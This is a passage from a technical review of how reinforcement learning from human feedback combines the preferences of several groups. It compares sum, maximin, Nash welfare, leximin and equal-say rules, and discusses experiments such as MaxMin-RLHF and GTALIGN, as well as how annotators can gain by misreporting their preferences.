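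Some parties may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No utility function fits such preferences, so none of the welfare functions applies. Here, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' preferences over each pair of responses, subtract an allowance for uncertainty, and choose the probability distribution over responses with the best worst-case result against any alternative. This resembles Nash learning from human feedback, except that each party counts equally regardless of how many comparisons it supplies. In a simulation with two parties, one of which supplied twice as many comparisons as the other, the method's shortfall shrank towards zero as the data grew, while pooling the comparisons left a shortfall that persisted.

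### Consensus statements and MaxMin-RLHF

In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had already fine-tuned language models to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on, and ranked candidate statements by several welfare functions from the power-mean family. According to Zhong and colleagues, improvements on one welfare function carried over to others in that work, as in their own simulation. This is plausible for consensus statements, which are meant to win broad approval, but less likely when every option leaves somebody badly off.

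Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained models to help the worst-served group. They began with a theorem about what happens to a minority when developers fit one reward model to everyone. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the feedback, and let $D$ be an upper limit on the size of the features. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much further group $u$'s choices lie from those of some comparison group than any other group's do. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the pooled reward parameters $\phi^*$ differ from the group's own parameters $\phi_u^*$ by at least

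$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The guaranteed error is therefore largest for a small group with unusual preferences. By the theorem, the policy trained on the pooled reward also falls short of the group's own best policy, and the gap widens as the group gets smaller or its preferences more unusual.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is narrower than the name suggests. It compares a shared policy with one tailored to a single group, and when groups disagree, any shared policy is worse for at least one group than that group's tailored policy. For example, the hospital's maximin choice, C, gives group 1 only 4.5 of its possible 10. The theorem is a reason to learn each group's rewards separately, but doing so won't remove the conflict between the groups.

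Their method first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats. The method then trains the policy in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drift. This is an abrupt version of the worst-case weights described earlier, since all the weight goes to one group at a time.

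As written, the algorithm compares rewards from separately fitted models. These rewards have no common zero, so the algorithm can't reliably identify which group is worst off.

A small experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Simulated users who wanted positive reviews supplied 80% of the data, and those who wanted short reviews supplied the other 20%. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the maximin model wrote positive, short ones. This was an easy case because neither group objected to what the other wanted.

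The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. It included three pairs of user groups with different preferences. The sorting stage placed every user in the correct group after four rounds. For one pair, Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers from each group, it was right 67% of the time for one and 70% for the other. When one group outnumbered the other two to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 49%. At ten to one, it fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

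GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won. Group A was the majority in the uneven mixtures.

| Pair | Judged by the preferences of | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, 1:1 | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1 | Group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
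| 2 | Group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2 | Group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | Group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3 | Group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

When the mixture went from even to ten to one, the minority's win rate fell by 7 or 8 points in each of the three pairs. With only 50 prompts, chance could easily move a single win rate by 7 points, but a similar drop in all three pairs is fairly good evidence that pooling hurts small groups.

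The evidence that maximin itself helps is weaker. The MaxMin-RLHF models learned their rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fair comparison is with the pooled model at a 1:1 ratio. Maximin's advantage over that model averages about 3 points. The majority also did slightly better under maximin in all three pairs, which suggests that the groups' wishes were fairly compatible or that the differences are partly noise.

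*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF's responses get worse for a minority group as the group's share of the data shrinks. Maximin training can protect a group only if the group's reward model is accurate, and a small group has little data to train one. The paper's remedy is to learn traits that the groups share, much as Zhong and colleagues do. If the groups have no traits in common, the method reduces to ordinary MaxMin-RLHF.

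Two studies of federated training, in which each group's feedback stays with that group, compare ways of combining the groups' rewards. *APPA* (2026) trained three models on questions about global opinions, combining rewards by the minimum, the average or its own adaptive rule. On one version of the task, the adaptive rule raised the worst-served group's alignment score from 0.66–0.72 before training to 0.81–0.84. Training on the minimum treated the groups fairly equally, but the worst-served group consistently scored lower than under the adaptive rule, and the average score was also lower.

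In principle this shouldn't happen, because if training found the best policy for each rule, no other rule could produce a higher minimum than maximin. One possible reason is that a policy update based on a single group ignores what the model could learn from the other groups' feedback. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also recommends an adaptive rule, which scored about 0.99 on an index that equals 1 when all groups get identical rewards. Groups that all do equally badly also score 1, so the index should be read alongside a measure of how well the groups do.

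Xiong and Singh prove that if their projection method's target is close to the best achievable minimum, the method reaches nearly the same minimum as MaxMin-RLHF's ideal solution. In their experiments, described earlier, each method did better in some of the comparisons.

### Training on a geometric mean

*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Nash welfare formula as a training reward. Each answer earns $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's score and $L$ is the language model's. The model's "welfare" is a weighted list of things its developers want.

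| Component | Weight in the user's score | Weight in the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not too much reasoning before the answer | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correct format | 0 | 0.2 |
| Quality of a payoff table | 0 | 0.2 |

These parties' interests conflict little, because a better answer raises both scores. The user's score rewards answers of 100 to 1,000 tokens and the model's rewards 500 to 1,500, so answers of 500 to 1,000 tokens suit both. The hospital's two groups, by contrast, rank the three behaviours in opposite orders.

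The payoff table is part of the model's written reasoning. Before it responds, the model estimates how much it and the user would each gain if it answered directly, asked a clarifying question, or answered and then asked a question. It does this for both clear and vague questions, then uses the six pairs of numbers to choose how to respond. The experiment combines two rules, because the training prompt instructs the model to pick the pair with the highest sum, while the reward for the finished answer is the geometric mean. The prompt also allows negative payoffs, for which a geometric mean makes no sense.

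Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on maths problems, writing tasks, ambiguous questions and safety prompts. The larger Qwen3-32B judged the answers. For comparison, they trained other versions on the user's score alone, the model's score alone, and an equally weighted sum of the two. The first version's geometric mean of the two scores was on average 7.2% higher than that of the best alternative on each test set. The next table compares the two rules that use both scores.

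| Test set | Trained on the sum: user, model | Trained on the geometric mean: user, model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 |
| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 |

The version trained on the geometric mean also has the higher sum of its two scores on all four test sets, for example 1.03 against 0.92 on maths. This is surprising because, if both runs had reached their optimum, the version trained on the sum would have the higher sum by definition. So at least part of the difference comes from how well the training went, as with the minimum in *APPA*. Perhaps the geometric mean gave the model a more useful signal when one score was low. That would be a good practical reason to use it, but it wouldn't show that Nash welfare is the right way to settle a conflict.

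The results are also noisy. To test whether the choice of weights mattered, Zhu and colleagues varied them by 0.1 and measured how often the answers reached the Pareto frontier. Their results list some sets of weights twice, with figures up to 2.9 percentage points apart. Many of the differences between the figures for different sets of weights are about that size.

Training on the geometric mean, which includes the second party's score, gave users a lower score on three of the four test sets than training on the user's score alone. The gap was largest for safety prompts, where users scored 0.622 with the geometric mean and 0.751 with the user's score alone. The judge still rated the quality of the answers higher under the geometric mean on all four sets. The two results can differ because the user's score also counts length and the amount of reasoning.

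In a small study, three people scored answers from 1 to 5. The original model averaged 3.46, a version trained only to imitate good examples averaged 3.73, and the version trained on the geometric mean averaged 4.15. The raters did not see answers from the version trained on the sum, so the study can't show whether people prefer one rule to the other.

The reward applies the formula to each answer and then averages the results, so it is expected welfare as defined earlier. A high user score on one prompt therefore can't make up for a low one on another. The reward's zero point is a score of 0 for each party rather than a disagreement point.

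Zhu and colleagues also show that a provider can change the model's choices after training by editing the payoff table while the model is reasoning. For instance, if users pay by the token, the provider can subtract that cost from their payoffs, and the model then answers directly instead of asking a question. The researchers acknowledge that others could misuse this. The provider also controls whose interests the second score represents, since it decides what goes into the table.

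### Bargaining over gradients

Nash-MTL (for multi-task learning), the 2022 method by Aviv Navon and colleagues mentioned earlier, treats each small step of training as a Nash bargain between the objectives. If objective $i$ has the loss gradient $g_i$, a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters lowers its loss by about $-g_i \cdot \Delta$. The method chooses the change that maximises the product of these improvements, among all changes up to a fixed length $\epsilon$:

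$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \log\big(-g_i \cdot \Delta\big).$$

In the earlier example with gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1), MGDA, which moves against the shortest weighted average of the gradients, lowers each loss by 1 with a step of length 1. The Nash step of the same length lowers the first loss by about 2.03 and the second by 0.70, so the product of the two reductions is about 1.42, compared with 1 for MGDA. Multiplying the first loss by 10 would change the MGDA step but not the Nash step.

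Bargaining over each step is different from maximising the Nash welfare of the final policy, because the disagreement point moves with the model. Suppose the hospital's chatbot has learned to follow A. Any move towards B hurts group 1, so no step benefits both groups and the bargaining ends at A. Maximising Nash welfare directly would move the chatbot to B despite group 1's loss, because B's Nash welfare is 24 and A's is 10.

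Lu and Jiang (2026) tested Nash-MTL, eight other existing methods and their own for interference, the problem in which training improves some objectives while others get worse. They trained three models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With Nash-MTL, accuracy ended at least 0.10 below its peak on both of the small Qwen2.5 models, but all three objectives improved on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Across all ten methods, Lu and Jiang counted interference in 19 of 30 runs, and 18 of those 19 were on the Qwen2.5 models. Nash-MTL's rescaling property did not prevent interference, which fits their finding that it can arise even when the gradients do not strongly conflict.

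In other tasks, training on a weighted sum also worsened results on the objective that was hardest to improve. When a model was trained with a plain sum to write short summaries of news articles, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful because they contained so little that could be wrong, but their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. In a programming task, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%. Of the five larger models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, all but Qwen3-8B-Base became less accurate on the maths problems.

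Multiplying the final scores would penalise a coverage near zero much more heavily than adding them does. But none of the nine methods maximises that product, so the study doesn't test Nash welfare as a rule for choosing between policies. Its results do allow a rough check on the new method, COVER, which raises the weight of an objective that is falling behind. With the highest target for accuracy, COVER raised the product of accuracy and brevity from 0.34 under the plain sum to 0.37, but lowered their total from 1.32 to 1.29. Leaving clarity aside, COVER moved the model towards the Nash solution, although it wasn't designed to.

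In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model by having two copies of it argue from opposing positions and try to agree on a plan. A judge scored the final answer, and failure to agree earned zero. No formula combined the two sides' utilities, so a plan that favoured one side could still earn full marks.

### Leximin, fixed priorities and current practice

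Nobody appears to have published a language model trained on full leximin. The closest work, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), concerns ordinary prediction and proposes models that minimise the largest error of any group, then the second-largest, and so on. The paper also defends minimising the largest error against the more common goal of giving every group the same error. If a model gives every group an error of 20%, switching to the model that minimises the largest error leaves no group worse off, because no group's error can then exceed 20%.

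Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained language models with a method that follows a different rule from leximin, despite the similar name. They rank the objectives in advance, for example with correct answers above brevity, and train a specialist model for each. When the main model writes a response, the method finds the highest-ranked objective on which the response falls short and corrects the model towards that objective's specialist. It removes any part of the correction that would work against a higher-ranked specialist. In a test on maths problems with two specialists, the main model kept all of the gains in accuracy and quality of reasoning and achieved 46.9% of the possible gain in brevity.

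Leximin instead gives priority to whichever party is worst off, and that party can change as the model improves. If the hospital ranked group 1 first, a fixed order would select A even if group 2 got nothing from it. Fixed priorities are better suited to objectives with an agreed order of importance, such as correctness and brevity, than to groups of people with equal claims.

There also seems to be no study that trains the same language model on the same data separately for the sum, Nash welfare and maximin, and then compares what each party gets. *APPA* compares the average with the minimum, and *GTALIGN* compares the sum with the geometric mean, but neither covers all three rules. In both papers, a model trained for one rule scored lower on that rule's own measure than a rival did, so a direct test would need several runs of each rule and some evidence that each had come close to its optimum.

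Outside researchers describe industry practice more fully than the laboratories do in the documents discussed so far. Lu and Jiang describe combining objectives into a single score as common practice, with weights that stay fixed or change during training. For fixed weights, they cite a 2025 report by the developers of Kimi, a family of Chinese models. Jang and colleagues, all affiliated with the AI company Cohere, likewise write that existing methods typically combine rewards into one score or merge specialist models, without explicitly protecting an order of priority. Their paper presents a research method and does not describe how Cohere trains its products. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT describes one reward model fitted to all the contractors' rankings, and Anthropic's system card describes training towards a written constitution. Neither description specifies how much one group's loss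 counts against another group's gain.

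## Strategic reports and the choice of parties

We have mostly taken the parties' utilities as given. In practice, a developer has to learn them from what people report or choose, and people who know how she will combine their answers may not answer honestly. Which lie would benefit them depends on the rule. In the table, the hospital picks a single behaviour and only one group lies.

| Rule | Choice if both are honest | The lie | New choice | What the liar really gets |
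|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | Group 2 multiplies its utilities by 10 | C | 4.5 instead of 1 |
| Maximin | C | Group 1 halves its utilities | B | 6 instead of 4.5 |
| Nash welfare | B | Group 1 claims that it would get 5 without a chatbot | A | 10 instead of 6 |

A group gains under the sum by exaggerating how much it cares, and under maximin by claiming to be worse off than it is. Group 1 could even get A by reporting its utilities divided by slightly more than 6.

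Under Nash welfare, group 1 can't change the outcome by rescaling its reported values, but it can by lying about its fallback. If it claims a fallback of 5, its gains are 5 from A and 1 from B, and C appears to leave it worse off than no agreement. The products are then 5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. Group 1 can also report its true fallback but understate B and C as worth only 2 each. The products for A, B and C become 10, 8 and 9, and A wins again. A party can therefore gain under Nash welfare by exaggerating how much better its favourite is than the other options.

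If both groups multiply their utilities by 10 under the sum, the lies cancel out and the hospital still picks A. Lies about fallbacks can do more damage. If group 1 claims a fallback of 5 and group 2 claims 3, only B satisfies both, so the hospital picks B, as it would with honest reports. But if group 2 claims 4.2 instead, no behaviour satisfies both, so the hospital launches nothing and both groups get 0. However, a developer can sometimes check a fallback, for example by asking whether patients really have a pharmacist to phone, but she can hardly check how strongly they feel.

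Annotators who only compare responses can lie in similar ways, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. An annotator who values C half a point more than B would honestly choose C about 62% of the time. If she always chooses C, her fitted preference becomes much stronger. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model of pooled RLHF, an annotator always benefits from exaggerating in this way, and benefits more the more she exaggerates.

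Asking parties only for yes or no answers removes the scale, but they can still gain by misreporting. Suppose a developer divides a chatbot's time among behaviours P, Q and R. Party 1 accepts P and Q, party 2 accepts only P, and party 3 accepts only R. Maximin splits the time equally between P and R, so party 1 is satisfied half the time. If party 1 claims to accept only Q, each behaviour gets a third of the time, and party 1 is satisfied two thirds of the time.

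The lie would backfire if the developer could withhold P from party 1, which would then be left with Q for a third of the time. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) shows that when such exclusion is possible, people can gain by lying under Nash welfare but not under the egalitarian rule. With a shared policy, exclusion is usually impossible, and *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) notes that both rules are then open to manipulation. For private goods, by contrast, *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that if each person either wants or doesn't want each item, a version of Nash welfare gives no group a reason to lie.

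### What honesty costs

An and Du treat collecting feedback as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people still behave as the designer wants. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to RLHF. In its model, each of $k$ annotators compares $n$ pairs of responses, and each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A dishonest annotator answers as if she had different weights, and a method is strategyproof if she can never gain by doing so. The goal is to maximise average utility.

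They show that MaxMin-RLHF fails this test, as does the method by Zhong and colleagues that allows for errors in the rewards, with the average as its welfare function. Suppose responses are scored on detail and caution, with (1/2, 1/2) for response $a$ and (3/4, 0) for response $b$. Annotator 1 cares only about detail and annotator 2 only about caution. The total utility is 1 for $a$ and 3/4 for $b$, so the sum selects $a$. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, her reported utility for $a$ falls to 0. The reported totals are then 1/2 for $a$ and 3/4 for $b$, so the sum selects $b$, and her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With slightly different preferences for annotator 2, the same lie works against maximin.

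One dishonest annotator can also make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else. In the paper's example, she pretends to care very strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, because the response with that feature also gives her a tiny benefit. Each of the other annotators cares only $1/(k-1)$ times as much as the maximum the model lets anyone report, so one annotator who reports the maximum can match all the others combined. This would be harder if the others also felt strongly.

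The main theorem is that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. The proof turns voting problems into RLHF problems, then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can select three or more outcomes and never rewards lying must always follow the same voter. A randomized rule that never rewards lying must be a lottery over rules that each follow one voter or choose between two fixed options.

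Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total utility of 9.9, but a rule that follows one annotator picks that person's favourite, with a total of about 1. A rule limited to two fixed options could pick the shared second choice only if it were one of the two.

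To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then selects the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Suppose three annotators give caution the weights 2, 1 and −5. The median is 1, so the chatbot becomes more cautious. The third annotator can't change this by reporting −500, and the others can't gain by exaggerating either. But the average weight is about −0.67, so less caution would give the group more utility. Taking the median protects against exaggeration by disregarding how strongly people feel, even when they report honestly.

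If the method knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Since it has to estimate them, annotator $i$ can gain at most about

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ and ignoring a constant factor. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa_i$ is large if the annotator's comparisons say little about some of the available policies. The comparisons have to cover every policy, not just the best one, because a lie could push training towards any of them. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit.

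With honest annotators, the shortfall in average utility is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but raises the second. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

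The first term also depends on the claim that the median weight approaches the average as more annotators join. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the median stays near 1 and the average near −0.2, however many people take part. The assumption of independent features is also strong, because it excludes cases where more detail unavoidably means less brevity. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real feedback.

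### Random dictatorship and limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the errors in estimating preferences and ask what a developer should do with them. Their model answers queries that each offer two options, and they measure each person's welfare relative to a coin toss between the options. Let $x_q$ be the difference between the two options' features in query $q$, and let $\theta$ be the model's parameters. The model's impact is the vector

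$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[x_q\left(\sigma(x_q \cdot \theta) - \tfrac12\right)\right].$$

A person with preference weights $\theta_n$ gets welfare $\theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta)$, which is linear in the impact, though not in the model's parameters. The possible impacts form the convex set described earlier, which is also symmetric around zero. Reversing all of a model's choices turns each person's gain into an equal loss.

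One strategyproof method is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws a person for each query, using fixed probabilities, and chooses what that person would choose. Your report matters only when you are drawn, and then honesty gets you what you want. A single model can replace this lottery, because the set of impacts is convex and so contains the lottery's average effect. More generally, you can't gain by lying if the developer settles each query by a vote in which extra support for an option never hurts it.

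Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled RLHF has the same effect on welfare as copying a randomly drawn annotator's answer to each query. RLHF is therefore strategyproof if annotators always pick the option they prefer. This is consistent with the earlier example in which voters manipulated the Borda count, because that rule picked one winner from three responses, whereas the model here chooses between two options with the probabilities it learned.

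In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible welfare. If a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, it mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the welfare loss using real choices from four settings.

| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who could receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
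| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the average gap between the shares of people who favour each option, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%. The loss was larger where opinion was more evenly divided. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features counted in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much each should count. That disagreement can still produce many split decisions, which may be why the food data had a larger loss than the language-model data.

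A developer who cares more about harm than about lying can maximise average welfare while requiring that each person get at least a minimum $b_n$. The solution also maximises a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below their minimum get extra weight. With equal starting weights and the earlier minimum of 2.5 for group 2, that group's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the hospital again gets (8, 2.5).

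If the developer sets every minimum to zero, nobody does worse than they would with a coin toss. If she instead raises a common minimum as far as possible, she gets maximin, with ties broken by the weighted sum. Maximin rewards people who understate their welfare, so limits on harm don't stop people from lying.

The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators. Under the sum, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship, some of them did worse than with a coin toss. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

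All these results assume that utilities are linear in the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this assumption by adding squared features, which clearly improved predictions of choices only for kidneys. There, using the linear model lost about 1% of the achievable welfare.

### Who counts as a party

Developers can also change the result by changing the list of parties. If the hospital splits group 2 into two identical groups without changing any patient's preferences, the sums become 12 for A, 14 for B and 13.5 for C, so B replaces A as the option with the highest sum. Unweighted Nash welfare still selects B, with a product of 96 against 91 for C. But if the hospital splits group 2 into three, C beats B by 410 to 384, and if it splits group 1 into three instead, A beats B by 1,000 to 864.

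Maximin's ranking never changes, because copying a party doesn't change the lowest utility. Leximin's ranking can change when the lowest utilities are tied. It ranks (3, 5) and (5, 3) equally, but if we split the second party into two identical ones, it prefers (3, 5, 5) to (5, 3, 3).

Weighting parties by size fixes the problem for the sum, as it did for Nash welfare. The developer must then know how many people each party represents, and the weights give groups a reason to inflate their membership. Maximin doesn't need this information, but a group can still gain by inventing a party that claims to be worse off than everyone else.

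The rules also differ in how much influence they give larger groups. If 99 people accept only one outcome and one person accepts only another, maximizing the sum always selects the majority's outcome, maximin selects each outcome half the time, and Nash welfare selects the majority's outcome 99% of the time and the other 1%. More generally, according to Aziz and colleagues, the egalitarian rule protects individuals but not coalitions, while Nash welfare gives a coalition influence in proportion to its size.

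A group's average utility can hide disagreement among its members. Suppose half of group 2 values A, B and C at 0, 2 and 8, and the other half values them at 2, 6 and 1. The group's averages are still 1, 4 and 4.5, so maximin selects C, although half the group gets only 1 from it. If the hospital treats the halves as separate parties, the lowest utilities are 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so maximin selects B. Only the size-weighted sum is guaranteed to select the same option however the hospital groups its patients.

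Treating every individual as a party would reveal all such disagreements but leave less data about each party. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how including one person's data changes the welfare of each other person. They then split each person's comparisons into two random halves and repeated the calculation on each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidneys, but only 0.39 for language-model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems.

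Developers also decide whose answers to include. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Inconsistent annotators tended to be more permissive. Using only the most consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the least consistent reversed it on 11. The paper recommends accounting for inconsistency, since some answers may not reflect a real opinion. But dropping inconsistent annotators would make the model stricter and give people another reason to fake certainty. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often justify such choices only in part, or not at all.

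### Equal outcomes and equal say

A party may be satisfied with its outcome and still object that it had no influence over the decision. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, give the example of two children who both prefer the front seat of a car, then the back right, then the back left. One always sits in the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. Their average satisfaction may be equal even though the first child never gets the front seat.

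In a bandit problem, a chooser repeatedly picks among options and has to learn their rewards by trying them. Caiata and colleagues consider the case where each option gives a reward to every party. They call a policy procedurally fair if we can divide its probability equally among the parties, with each party's share going entirely to its favourite options. With two parties, each is guaranteed a favourite option at least half the time.

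Nash welfare doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one party values two options at 1 and 0.99, and the other values them at 0 and 1. Nash welfare always selects the second option, so the first party never gets its favourite. In the hospital, Nash welfare selects B, which is neither group's favourite. Equal say would require choosing A half the time and C half the time.

Caiata and colleagues compared the rules in 7,776 simulated problems and in one based on 50 real voters who had ranked four options. They scored policies on total utility, as a fraction of the maximum, and on equal say. The equal-say score measures how much of the parties' equal shares we can assign to their favourite options. If two of three parties prefer one option and the third prefers another, a policy that follows each option half the time scores 5/6 on equal say.

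| Rule | Equal say, simulated | Total utility, simulated | Equal say, voters | Total utility, voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Maximin | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Equal say lost fairly little utility in these tests, partly because of their design. Every voter had the same utilities for a first, second, third and fourth choice, and all the simulated parties' utilities came from the same distribution. No group therefore had much more at stake than the others, the situation in which random dictatorship loses the most utility. In the earlier example with ten annotators and a shared second choice, equal say would lose about 90% of the possible utility.

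People who judge policies by welfare can reply that equal say sometimes gives one party a very small gain and another a large loss. In the example with utilities (1, 0.99) and (0, 1), it raises the first party from 0.99 to 0.995 and lowers the second from 1 to 0.5. Equal say can even make everyone worse off. Both hospital groups would rather have A a third of the time and B the rest than have A and C half the time each, so refusing that trade seems hard to defend as a way to respect their voices.

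Caiata and colleagues accept this inefficiency. They argue that a good second choice can't replace influence over a decision, and cite research showing that people value a fair process for its own sake. In one case, a woman left traffic court angry because the judge had dismissed her ticket without hearing her argument. A welfarist can answer that if people value being heard, their utilities should include it. But a reward model fitted to comparisons of responses would miss this value, because annotators never compare ways of making the decision.

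Equal say can also remove the incentive to lie. If each party has a single favourite, it is equivalent to random dictatorship, so none of the lies in the first table would work. When parties simply accept or reject each outcome, Aziz and colleagues recommend a variant that is also strategyproof but wastes less, because it gives each party's share to whichever of its accepted outcomes has the most support overall. In the hospital, the trade between A and B is worth at most a quarter of a point to either group. A developer who can't check what the groups tell her might reasonably give up that gain in return for honest reports.
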